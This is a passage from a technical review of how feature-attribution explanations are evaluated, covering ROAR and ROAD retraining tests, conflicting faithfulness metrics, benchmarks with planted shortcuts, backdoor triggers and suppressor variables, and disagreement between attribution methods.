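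Redundancy causes a bigger problem with photographs because neighbouring pixels are so similar. Removing scattered pixels destroys little information, even if the original network used exactly those pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a retraining test on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, in which accuracy did not fall for Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or a version of SHAP until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did much better. The paper's own method matched Grad-CAM once its maps were smoothed.

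*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that an attribution with less information about the model can get a better ROAR score, and finds that blurring attribution maps often improves their scores. Blurring doesn't use the model, so the improvement can't come from a better account of what the model does.

### Information in the shape of the gap

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another problem with ROAR in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose a network must say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so the tester paints over it. The retrained network can still get every answer right by finding the painted area, so accuracy doesn't fall and the good attribution gets a bad score.

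They describe this with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels, and $V$ the altered image. Then

$$I(V; C) = I(C; V \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid V).$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the mask's shape. The third term can offset the second, but it is zero if the network can work out the mask from the altered image, as it can when one fixed colour replaces the removed pixels.

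Rong and colleagues tested how much class information the masks contain by training a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without pixel values. For one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A random mask contains no information about the class, so this leak probably explains part of ROAR's finding that standard methods do worse than random. The leak also penalizes most heavily the maps whose shape varies with the class, although such variation is desirable in an explanation of the label.

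Their solution makes the removed pixels hard to spot by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. They rank eight attribution methods by removing either the most or the least important pixels first, with and without retraining. The table gives the rank correlation between these rankings.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy interpolation |
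|---|---|---|
| Most versus least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most versus least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With versus without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With versus without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The order of removal completely changed the ranking of the methods when removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, but the rankings mostly agreed when the pixels were interpolated. With interpolation, retraining made so little difference that Rong and colleagues dropped it from their test, which they call ROAD ("remove and debias"). ROAD takes about 33 seconds per method, compared with more than an hour for ROAR.

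The ranking of methods also changed with how the removed pixels were filled in. When the most important pixels were removed first, the version of Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies ranked last of four with a fixed colour fill. With interpolation it ranked first, ahead of the squared version that had done so well in ROAR. These rankings come from CIFAR-10, which Hooker and colleagues didn't use, but a result that depends this much on how the tester fills in removed pixels is weak evidence about any method.

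Agreement between two orders of removal doesn't prove that either ranking is right, since both could share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found that blurring often improves ROAD scores as well. Interpolation may contribute to this, because it can restore an isolated pixel from its neighbours but not the middle of a large gap.

### Newer attempts at a fair perturbation

A tester can avoid strange inputs by replacing the removed features with values that are realistic given the features that remain. Sarpong and Commey describe the version used for Shapley values, which averages the score over inputs that share those remaining features. The tester then has to estimate how all the features depend on one another, which is hard when there are thousands of them. This method also changes what the attribution measures, because a feature the model ignores can get credit for being correlated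 with one it uses.

An altered image can produce the expected score by a different route through the network than the original image does. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines such cases by comparing how the network processes the two images. It also uses a black image to check whether evidence for the target class can appear without a picture. If it can, a rising insertion curve may partly reflect the mask rather than the pixels it reveals.

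*Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) divides the model's response into the three components in its title to find out which of them change with the perturbation procedure. On ImageNet-9, a dataset of photographs in nine broad classes, switching to a procedure that reveals nested patches raised the total response by roughly 80%, but most of the increase was contradiction and fragility. Someone who looked only at the total could have mistaken the increase for much stronger evidence.

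### A direct test of direction

Most of these tests don't examine positive and negative attributions separately. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) do so in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using features inside a language model instead of pixels or words. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature has one recognizable meaning. Their autoencoder produced 32,768 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters.

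The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses these features to predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They computed SHAP values for the probe's log-odds and averaged them over 2,000 sentences.
2. They increased one feature at a time at the last word of a sentence, ran the rest of the language model, and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".
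3. They compared the attributions with these changes across 116 features that were active reasonably often and had a nonzero weight in the probe.

The explained score and the measured effect are both contrasts between two outcomes, so a failure here can't be due to explaining only one class's logit. The table gives rank correlations for size, which ignore signs, and for direction, which include them.

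| | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| The probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |

The SHAP values modestly predicted the size of a feature's effect on the model but not its direction. The weights predicted the direction much better, but their correlation with size wasn't statistically significant. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave the same values as SHAP because the three methods are identical for a linear probe. With a small neural network as the probe, the SHAP values had a correlation of 0.279 with size and a non-significant correlation of −0.157 with direction.

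The near-zero correlation for direction is less surprising than it looks. For a linear probe, the averaged SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average over the 2,000 test sentences, and $\mu_j$ is its average over 100 training sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference between the averages is mostly sampling noise, and its sign is close to a coin toss. Increasing the feature moves the probe's score in the direction of $w_j$ regardless. The correlation would therefore be near zero even if the probe were a perfect model of the language model. This is the missed-payments problem again, in which a contribution's sign depends on which side of the baseline the input falls.

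The same formula may explain part of the result for size. The sampling noise is larger for features whose activations vary more, and the experiment increased each feature in proportion to its usual activation. The noise and the increase therefore both depend on the feature's scale, which the weights do not include.

SHAP values for individual sentences provide a fairer test. Most features are zero most of the time, so an active feature is usually above its average, and its contribution normally has the same sign as its weight. Xie and Al-Moubayed set active features to zero in 100 sentences and measured the effect of each. The correlation for direction averaged 0.144, compared with −0.311 for the averaged SHAP values, so individual attributions contained a little information about direction.

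The rest of the error may not come from SHAP. The attributions explain the probe, while the interventions measure effects on the language model, and a feature can help the probe recognize positive reviews without shifting the model toward "wonderful". The word pair is also an imperfect measure of sentiment. When the researchers deleted the one emotional word in a sentence, the measure moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases.

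Changing the feature at every word instead of only the last preserved the main pattern. The correlations were 0.241 and 0.034 for SHAP, and 0.356 for the direction of the weights. The pattern was less reliable in smaller samples. In ten random draws of 20 features each, none of the 80 tests for the linear probe remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The study also covers only one small model, one layer and one task.

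### Opposite verdicts on the same explanations

Even without problems of measurement, two tests can disagree about which explanation is more faithful. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency with a model of four on-off features. All four are on, and the score is 20. It depends on which features remain:

| Features left on | Score |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 8 |
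| 1, 3 and 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

They then compare three attributions. For infidelity, they switch off one feature at a time. For the other two tests, they use the two features with the highest contributions as the explanation.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
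|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions does best on a different test. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) correctly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But it has the worst sufficiency, because its top two features, 1 and 2, keep only 1 of the 20 points on their own. The attribution (2, 4, 3, 1) has the best sufficiency, and (2, 1, 4, 3) has the best comprehensiveness. The tests disagree even though switching a feature off never raises the score.

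Sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict because features interact. If the score were a sum of separate feature contributions, removing a set of features would lower it by exactly what those features contribute, and keeping only that set would lower it by exactly what the others contribute. The two tests would rank all pairs of features in the same order. Infidelity could still conflict with them, because doubling every attributed contribution changes its result without changing which features rank highest.

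### Choosing a test

Shanklin and colleagues argue that tests can conflict in this way without any of them being wrong. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate, but a list of contributions can be read as a prediction of the effect of each removal, a claim that the top features are enough to produce the output, or a claim that the output depends on them. A tester has to decide which inputs to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues propose justifying these decisions by what the explanation is about, the rules that govern it, and the purpose it serves.

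A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley value, with an approved applicant's profile as the baseline. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that this profile should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. The official guidance gives a comparison with applicants at or just above the passing score as one example. Such a comparison also tells the applicant more about what to improve. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration used a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile of every measure.

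The case for Shapley values themselves is less clear. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

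Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone has the opposite flaw. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any blame. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases. Their approach shows which choices need a justification, and in this example it determines which comparison profile to use but not how to treat interactions.

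By the same reasoning, A's lead over B is the score to track when asking why a classifier chose A over B. Among these tests, infidelity is the closest match for a user who wants to interpret the signs and sizes of the contributions, provided the perturbations resemble the changes the user has in mind. A deletion curve is enough for someone who only wants to know which regions to inspect first. For a single suspected region, it is simpler to change the input and rerun the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues advise, filling the removed region in several ways.

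## Tests where the right answer is known

An attribution for an ordinary photograph is hard to check because nobody knows the correct contributions. Some researchers therefore design tests with a known answer. They disconnect part of an image from the output so that it can't affect the score, plant a mark in the training data that a network must use to do well, or generate the data from a formula so that they know which features carry information about the class. They can then compare an attribution with the known answer instead of with the network's response to a damaged image.

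A network can use a feature that carries no information about the class, and researchers disagree about whether an attribution should highlight such a feature.

### Grids built from several classes

The grid pointing game joins images of different classes into one picture and measures how much of a class's positive attribution falls on its own image. Gairola and colleagues used this kind of grid for their "bighorn" maps. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive contribution of pixel $p$, the score for image $i$ is

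$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{image } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{\text{all } p} A^+(p)}.$$

In a 2-by-2 grid, a map that spreads its contributions evenly scores 0.25, and one that puts them all on the correct image scores 1.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, point out that an attribution method can score low even when it describes the network accurately. One of their grids contains two dogs of different species. The network classified each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid the second dog affected the logit for the first dog's species. A map that highlights both dogs may therefore be faithful to the network.

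To remove this ambiguity, they pass each image through the network's convolutional layers separately and give it its own final classifier. The score for the top-left image can't depend on any other image, so any attribution to another image is an error. They also put a second image of the same class in the bottom-right corner, to catch methods that highlight whatever looks like the class. They made 2,000 attributions per method with two ImageNet networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. Some methods highlighted images that couldn't have affected the score.

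The formulas suggest which methods are at risk of highlighting disconnected pixels. The plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all give a disconnected pixel exactly zero, because changing it doesn't change the score. Grad-CAM averages each feature map's gradient over the whole grid and applies that average everywhere, so it can highlight a disconnected image that contains the same pattern as a connected one.

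Rao and colleagues also found that some methods scored higher because of the layer at which people usually apply them. Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of a network, which is easier than explaining all of it. When they compared methods at the same layer, some of the differences essentially vanished. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a similar effect in a test that counts a hit if any of a map's highest-ranked pixels lies on the object. LIME gives whole regions the same value, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie for the highest rank. Picking one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage of LIME and of KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also scores whole regions.

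We can use a disconnected grid to prove that some contributions are impossible, but not that the remaining ones explain the choice of label. For example, a map that puts all its attribution on fur shared by two dog breeds gets a perfect score as long as the fur is in the right cell. Rao and colleagues also used only images that the network had classified with at least 0.99 confidence. This keeps the cells' classes apart, but it excludes the close decisions, where Wang and Wang's per-class maps did worst.

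### Planted shortcuts

If every X-ray from a cancer clinic carries a timestamp, a network may learn to rely on the timestamp instead of the rest of the image. Planting such a shortcut on purpose seems to provide a right answer to check attributions against. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) used planted features this way and found that some methods were more likely than others to credit the wrong features.

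But a network doesn't have to use a shortcut that predicts the label perfectly if the original image predicts it too. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) checked an earlier dataset that paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds. A network could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone, or both, so an attribution map that highlighted the animal wasn't necessarily wrong.

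Zhou and colleagues solve this by making the original image useless. Their procedure for a two-class problem has three steps:

1. Keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. With $r = 0.5$, the labels are random.
2. Add an artifact, such as a watermark, to the images whose new label is positive.
3. Train a network on the result. Without using the artifact, its expected accuracy can't exceed the larger of $r$ and $1 - r$.

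With random labels, a network that is nearly always right must be relying almost entirely on the artifact. They trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, each with one of five artifacts: a blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. Accuracy was above 95% for 70% of the networks. They then measured the share of the total attribution that fell in the region $F$ where the artifact could appear,

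$$\frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|},$$

which should be close to 1.

None of the five methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently confined its attribution to the region of the image that contained information about the label. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution there. The region covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%.

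The region $F$ has to include every place where an artifact could appear for any class. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network can recognise a negative image by the absence of a watermark at the top. Earlier tests that counted only the target class's own artifact would have marked a correct attribution to the top edge as wrong.

However, the score uses absolute values, so it doesn't test signs. A map that showed the watermark as strong evidence against the positive class would score as well as one that showed it as strong evidence in favour. Zhou and colleagues' result is good evidence that the methods assign importance to irrelevant regions, but it doesn't show whether they give relevant regions the correct sign.

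### Shortcuts the user doesn't suspect

Rerunning the model is enough to check a suspected watermark, so attributions would be more useful for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three kinds of explanation on models that verifiably relied on a planted signal: feature attributions, explanations in terms of human concepts, and rankings of the training examples that influenced a prediction. All three were ineffective at detecting this reliance when the user didn't know what signal to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heatmap over a blurred background looks much like a heatmap over any other background, so a user would have to guess that the blur mattered.

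Adebayo and colleagues also found that feature attributions could point to a spurious signal in models that didn't rely on it. A highlighted hospital tag is therefore a reason to rerun the model without the tag, but it doesn't prove that the tag affected the label. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to score very different kinds of explanation on the same scale.

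### A backdoor with a known trigger

In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that a small pattern, the trigger, makes the network output a label of the attacker's choice. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, turn this attack into a test called BackX. It works as follows:

1. Add the trigger to some of the training images, change their labels to the target class, and retrain the network.
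2. Add the trigger to a test image of another class, so that the network outputs the target class.
3. Compute an attribution for the target class.
4. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with the same pixels from the clean image, and run the network again.

If the attribution is right, the replaced pixels are the trigger and the original label comes back. The experimenter has both versions of the image, so the replacement pixels can come from the original instead of being grey or blurred. The partly restored image lies between two images the network can handle, although Yang and colleagues accept that this doesn't entirely remove the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

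They measure how often the target label survives, and what fraction of the trigger the top pixels contain, which they call trigger recall. A third measure tracks the logits of both the target class $t$ and the true class $y$. Let $x$ be the clean image, $\tilde x$ the image with the trigger and $\hat x$ the partly restored one. The measure averages

$$\left(\frac{f_y(\hat x) - f_y(\tilde x)}{f_y(x) - f_y(\tilde x)}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{f_t(\hat x) - f_t(x)}{f_t(\tilde x) - f_t(x)}\right)^2.$$

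Suppose adding the trigger lowers the true class's logit from 8 to 5 and raises the target's from 1 to 10. Restoring both logits gives a score of 2, while restoring only the target's gives 1. A method might score 1 this way if it finds pixels that the target's logit is sensitive to but doesn't find what suppressed the true class. All nine methods in the study were better at lowering the target's logit than at restoring the true class's.

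This test is useful for comparing explained outputs because trigger recall depends only on where the trigger is. It doesn't favour logits or probabilities as Wang and Wang's pixel-nudging test did. Yang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset.

| Kind of method | Logit or probability | Contrastive output compared with the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and FullGrad | Generally better with the probability | Similar for FullGrad; conflicting statements about Grad-CAM |
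| Gradient methods | Recall better with the logit; label recovery varied | Worse |
| Path methods, such as Integrated Gradients | Better with the logit | Similar |

Yang and colleagues used Wang and Wang's contrastive output. In discussing the results, they say it fell short for class activation maps and gradient methods, but in their summary they say it was especially competitive for some methods, including class activation maps. They classify FullGrad as a class activation method, which may explain part of the contradiction. Either way, contrast did not generally make the methods better at finding the trigger.

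That result is consistent with the blurring experiments on birds. A trigger strongly supports one class and gives no comparable support to any other, so it meets Lipton's condition that a good contrastive explanation cite a cause of the chosen label with no counterpart for the alternatives. The target's own attribution should therefore highlight the trigger about as well as a contrast does. Per-class maps fail on seabirds because the same feathers support two species, and BackX plants no features that support two classes.

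The difference between explaining logits and probabilities also shrank as the number of classes grew. Yang and colleagues attribute this to softmax spreading probability over more classes. Alternatively, the weighted contrast may behave more like the mean contrast when there are many weak rivals, and the mean contrast barely differs from the winner's own attribution. The three datasets also differ in image size and content, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

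Gradient methods consistently found the trigger better when Yang and colleagues discarded the signs of the contributions. This makes sense because a negative gradient means that brightening the pixel would lower the score. A dark pixel in the trigger can therefore have a negative gradient even though it is essential to the target label.

### Features that only cancel noise

Consider a classifier with two features. The class $z$ is either +1 or −1. The first feature measures it with some added noise $\eta$, and the second measures only the noise:

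$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The score $x_1 - x_2$ equals $z$ exactly, so a classifier that uses it is always right. The two features have weights of 1 and −1, although $x_2$ on its own carries no information about the class. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. A classifier that used only $x_1$ would be right about 69% of the time if the noise were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.

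*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of the blood marker used to diagnose it differs between them. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A doctor who sees that sex strongly influenced the diagnosis could wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

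The table gives the contributions for two inputs of class +1, using gradient times input, Integrated Gradients or Shapley values with a baseline of zeros. Zero is also the average value of both features.

| | Noise = 3 | Noise = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 4 and 3 | −2 and −3 |
| Contribution of $x_1$ | +4 | −2 |
| Contribution of $x_2$ | −3 | +3 |
| Score | 1 | 1 |

For the second input, the only feature with any information about the class appears as evidence against the correct label, and all the support seems to come from the noise measurement. The sizes of the contributions are no more informative, since with noise of 30 they would be +31 and −30 and the score would still be 1. Contrasting the two classes doesn't help either, because $x_1 - x_2$ is already the difference between their scores.

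Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a more general case in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. If the correlation is $c$ and the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best classifier's weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

With $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, the ratio is −1.01, so the suppressor has slightly more weight than the informative feature. By the formulas in the analysis, deleting the suppressor, $x_2$, from this classifier raises its mean squared error from 0.23 to 0.48. An attribution that highlights the suppressor would therefore score well on a perturbation test that deletes features. The 12 uninformative features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data were suppressors too.

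One method, Pattern, does give the suppressor zero. It computes the covariance between a feature and the classifier's score over the whole dataset, instead of using the feature's weight. In the two-feature example, the covariance of $x_2$ with the score is the covariance of the noise with the class, which is 0. The covariance of $x_1$ with the score is 1.

### The suppressor benchmark

To test how common methods treat suppressors, Wilming, Budding and colleagues generated images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal was in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a distracting pattern unrelated to the class was in the upper-left and upper-right corners. A classifier could therefore use the upper-right corner to remove the distracting pattern from the upper-left one. All the pixels also had some correlated noise.

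They created 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. Accuracy was nearly perfect at the highest strength. They then measured how well each method's map separated the pixels related to the class from the rest. Their main score is the probability that a randomly chosen related pixel ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one, so guessing gives 0.5.

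Scores for LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, and Pattern approached a perfect score. LRP and the shuffling methods gave the upper-right corner, which had no class information, much more importance than the lower-left corner, which had only class information.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend Pattern to neural networks, also did very well. But their maps for a single image closely matched their average maps for the whole dataset and barely resembled the image. The original Pattern method gives the same list for every input by design. Such a list can describe which pixels relate to the class in general, but it can't explain why one image got +1 and another −1.

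### A local method for reducing suppressor attributions

PatternLocal, which Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) introduced in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, tries to combine the covariance idea with an explanation of one input. It begins with a simple linear approximation of the model near the input, such as LIME's. It then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those close to the input, and computes how each feature varies with the approximation's output $\tilde y$:

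$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ keeps the result stable when data is scarce. Gjølbye and colleagues use $\tilde y$ instead of the true label because an explanation based on the true label would describe the task rather than the model.

They illustrate the method with two independent signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a noise term $d$. The features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the class depends on whether the signals have the same sign. The best score is

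$$(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2.$$

The gradient is $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1 - s_2)$. When $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$, this equals (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor $x_3$ looks as important as $x_1$. Computing covariances over all the data gives importances in the proportions 1, 2 and 0.

The suppressor can still get some importance when a method weights nearby examples only by distance. Gjølbye and colleagues say it always gets exactly zero in this case, but their calculation uses the covariances of the unweighted data. If both signals and the noise have a variance of 1, and the weights follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the suppressor gets about 29% as much importance as $x_1$. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the result approaches the gradient, so a more local explanation removes less of the suppressor's attribution.

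The experiments used 40,000 images of simple block shapes hidden in noise. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes could move and rotate. But two edge detectors matched or beat it on moving shapes in correlated noise, probably because the shapes had sharp outlines. Gjølbye and colleagues also show examples from brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack clear edges. In these examples, the edge detectors failed and PatternLocal located the lesions better than LIME did.

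Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings on separate images by comparing its maps with the known answers. Ordinary users can't do this because a real network has no known answers to tune against, and the neighbourhood's width seems to matter a lot. The method also needs training data similar to the input, with objects in roughly the same positions, so it suits brain scans better than photographs of birds.

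### Right about the model or right about the data

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard any importance given to a suppressor as a failure. They propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the true class. They base this requirement on what people want from explanations. A doctor may reject a good model because the explanation highlights a factor known to be unrelated to the disease, and a scientist may look for a link that doesn't exist. They list gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LRP among the methods that violate the requirement.

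One could reply that the model does use $x_2$. Changing the recorded value of $x_2$ from 3 to 5 lowers the score from 1 to −1 and flips the label. An attribution of zero to $x_2$ would hide this, and would break Zhou and colleagues' starting rule that an attribution shouldn't miss a feature of fundamental importance to the model. On this view, the attribution is correct about the model, and the mistake is to read it as a claim about the data. Wilming and colleagues partly accept this. They list $x_2$ among the features that influence the model, and agree that finding such features can help with debugging.

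Haufe and colleagues answer that the idea of "using a feature" is itself unclear. They give an example in which $x_1 = y - x_2$, where $y$ is the true class and $x_2$ is independent of it. The best score, $x_1 + x_2$, is exactly $y$ because adding $x_2$ cancels its effect on $x_1$. The model therefore gives weight to $x_2$, but its output is statistically independent of $x_2$. A hiring model could likewise give weight to an applicant's sex to remove the effect of sex on some other measurement.

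Much of the disagreement seems to be about which change the user has in mind. In the first example, editing the recorded value of $x_2$ changes the score one for one. If the noise changes in the real world, $x_1$ and $x_2$ move together and the score stays the same. An attribution that treats features separately describes the edit, so it would be correct for someone investigating a faulty sensor but badly misleading for someone deciding whether the noise affects diagnoses.

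In one sense, the suppressor can also explain a particular label. For the input with noise of −3, $x_1$ is −2, which on its own suggests the wrong class. Learning that the noise was −3 corrects this. Shapley values can represent the correction if each set of known features is assigned the expected score given those features. With the noise's standard deviation at 2, knowing only $x_1 = -2$ gives an expected score of −0.46, and knowing only $x_2$ gives 0. The Shapley values are then 0.27 for $x_1$ and 0.73 for $x_2$. When the noise is +3, $x_1$ is 4, which already points to the right class, and the Shapley values are 0.88 for $x_1$ and 0.12 for $x_2$.

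Under Haufe and colleagues' requirement, the 0.73 is an error, because $x_2$ isn't associated with the class. But without $x_2$, a classifier would have chosen the other label for that input. The reply therefore has the better case on why a classifier chose one label over another, and a method that always gives suppressors zero leaves out part of the answer. Their requirement fits better when someone is using the explanation to learn about the disease. Even so, showing the two features together, with a joint contribution of +1 and a note that one corrects the other, would be more helpful than listing separate contributions of −2 and +3.

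### From planted signals to ordinary models

Failure on planted data is easier to generalise than success. A method that highlights a disconnected image is wrong, and it may make the same mistake on an ordinary network. Finding a trigger shows only that a method can find a small, strong signal that decides the label by itself. Haufe and colleagues similarly describe benchmarks as partial validation, useful mainly for exposing failures. *AttributionLab* (2023) tests attributions in a fully synthetic setting. It acknowledges that such settings may look primitive next to real data, and presents them as a laboratory check before a method goes into use.

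We also don't know how often suppressors mislead people in practice. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather and objects in front of the target could act as suppressors in photographs. Wilming and colleagues say the size of the problem may differ considerably between fields, and they don't claim that their numbers hold elsewhere. They recommend that before relying on an attribution method, researchers test it on simulated data that resembles their own and has known answers. This would at least test the method on correlations like those in their real data.

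Planted tests also leave out features that help both the winning class and its closest rival, the situation in which per-class attributions seem to do worst. Zhou and colleagues' networks and the suppressor classifiers choose between two classes, so there is only one possible foil. The backdoor trigger supports a single class, and the grids use images that the network classifies with high confidence.

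Such a test wouldn't be hard to build. Researchers could add two coloured marks, each either red or blue, at fixed places on random photographs. The four colour combinations would define four classes, with A as red-red, B as red-blue and C as blue-red. An accurate network can tell A from B only by the second mark, and A from C only by the first. A's own attribution is the same for either rival, so it can't correctly explain both why the network chose A over B and why it chose A over C.

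## Disagreement between methods and between equally accurate models

The correct attribution for an ordinary model isn't known, so people often compute attributions with several methods and see whether they agree. If two methods disagree about the same prediction of one model, either they measure different things or at least one of them is wrong. Attributions can also disagree when one method is applied to several equally accurate models. Those attributions can all be right, because each describes a different model.

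### Several methods, one prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers weren't comparable across methods. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with which signs. One complained that a past bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

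Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four of them look at the $k$ features with the largest absolute contributions in each explanation:

- Feature agreement is the share of the $k$ features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement is the share that appear in both lists at the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that appear in both lists with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

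The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. One is Spearman's rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

Agreement between two methods can be low even when neither contains a mistake. For example, the bank's linear model from earlier has a weight of −2 for missed payments, and we can add a weight of 0.5 for years as a customer. An applicant has missed one payment and has been a customer for 10 years, while the averages are three missed payments and four years.

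| | Missed payments | Years as a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −2 | +0.5 |
| Gradient times input | −2 | +5 |
| Shapley value, compared with the average | +4 | +3 |

With $k = 2$, the measures come out as follows.

| Explanations compared | Feature | Rank | Sign | Signed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient and Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
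| Gradient times input and Shapley value | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three explanations are correct. The gradient gives the effect of one more missed payment or one more year, gradient times input compares the applicant with someone with zeros for both, and the Shapley value compares her with the average applicant.

Krishna and colleagues found much the same pattern on two tabular datasets, one on credit and one, COMPAS, that labels criminal defendants as having a high or low risk of reoffending. For both logistic regression and neural networks, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. In a linear model, the first pair returns the weights, and the second returns each weight times the feature's value if the baseline is zero. Much of this disagreement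 would therefore remain even if every method worked perfectly.

Disagreement was worse on text. For a network that sorts news into four topics, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. But rank agreement is a very strict measure. If two methods rank the same 11 words in the same order, except that one puts the other's first word last, rank agreement is 0, even though feature agreement is 1 and the rank correlation is 0.5.

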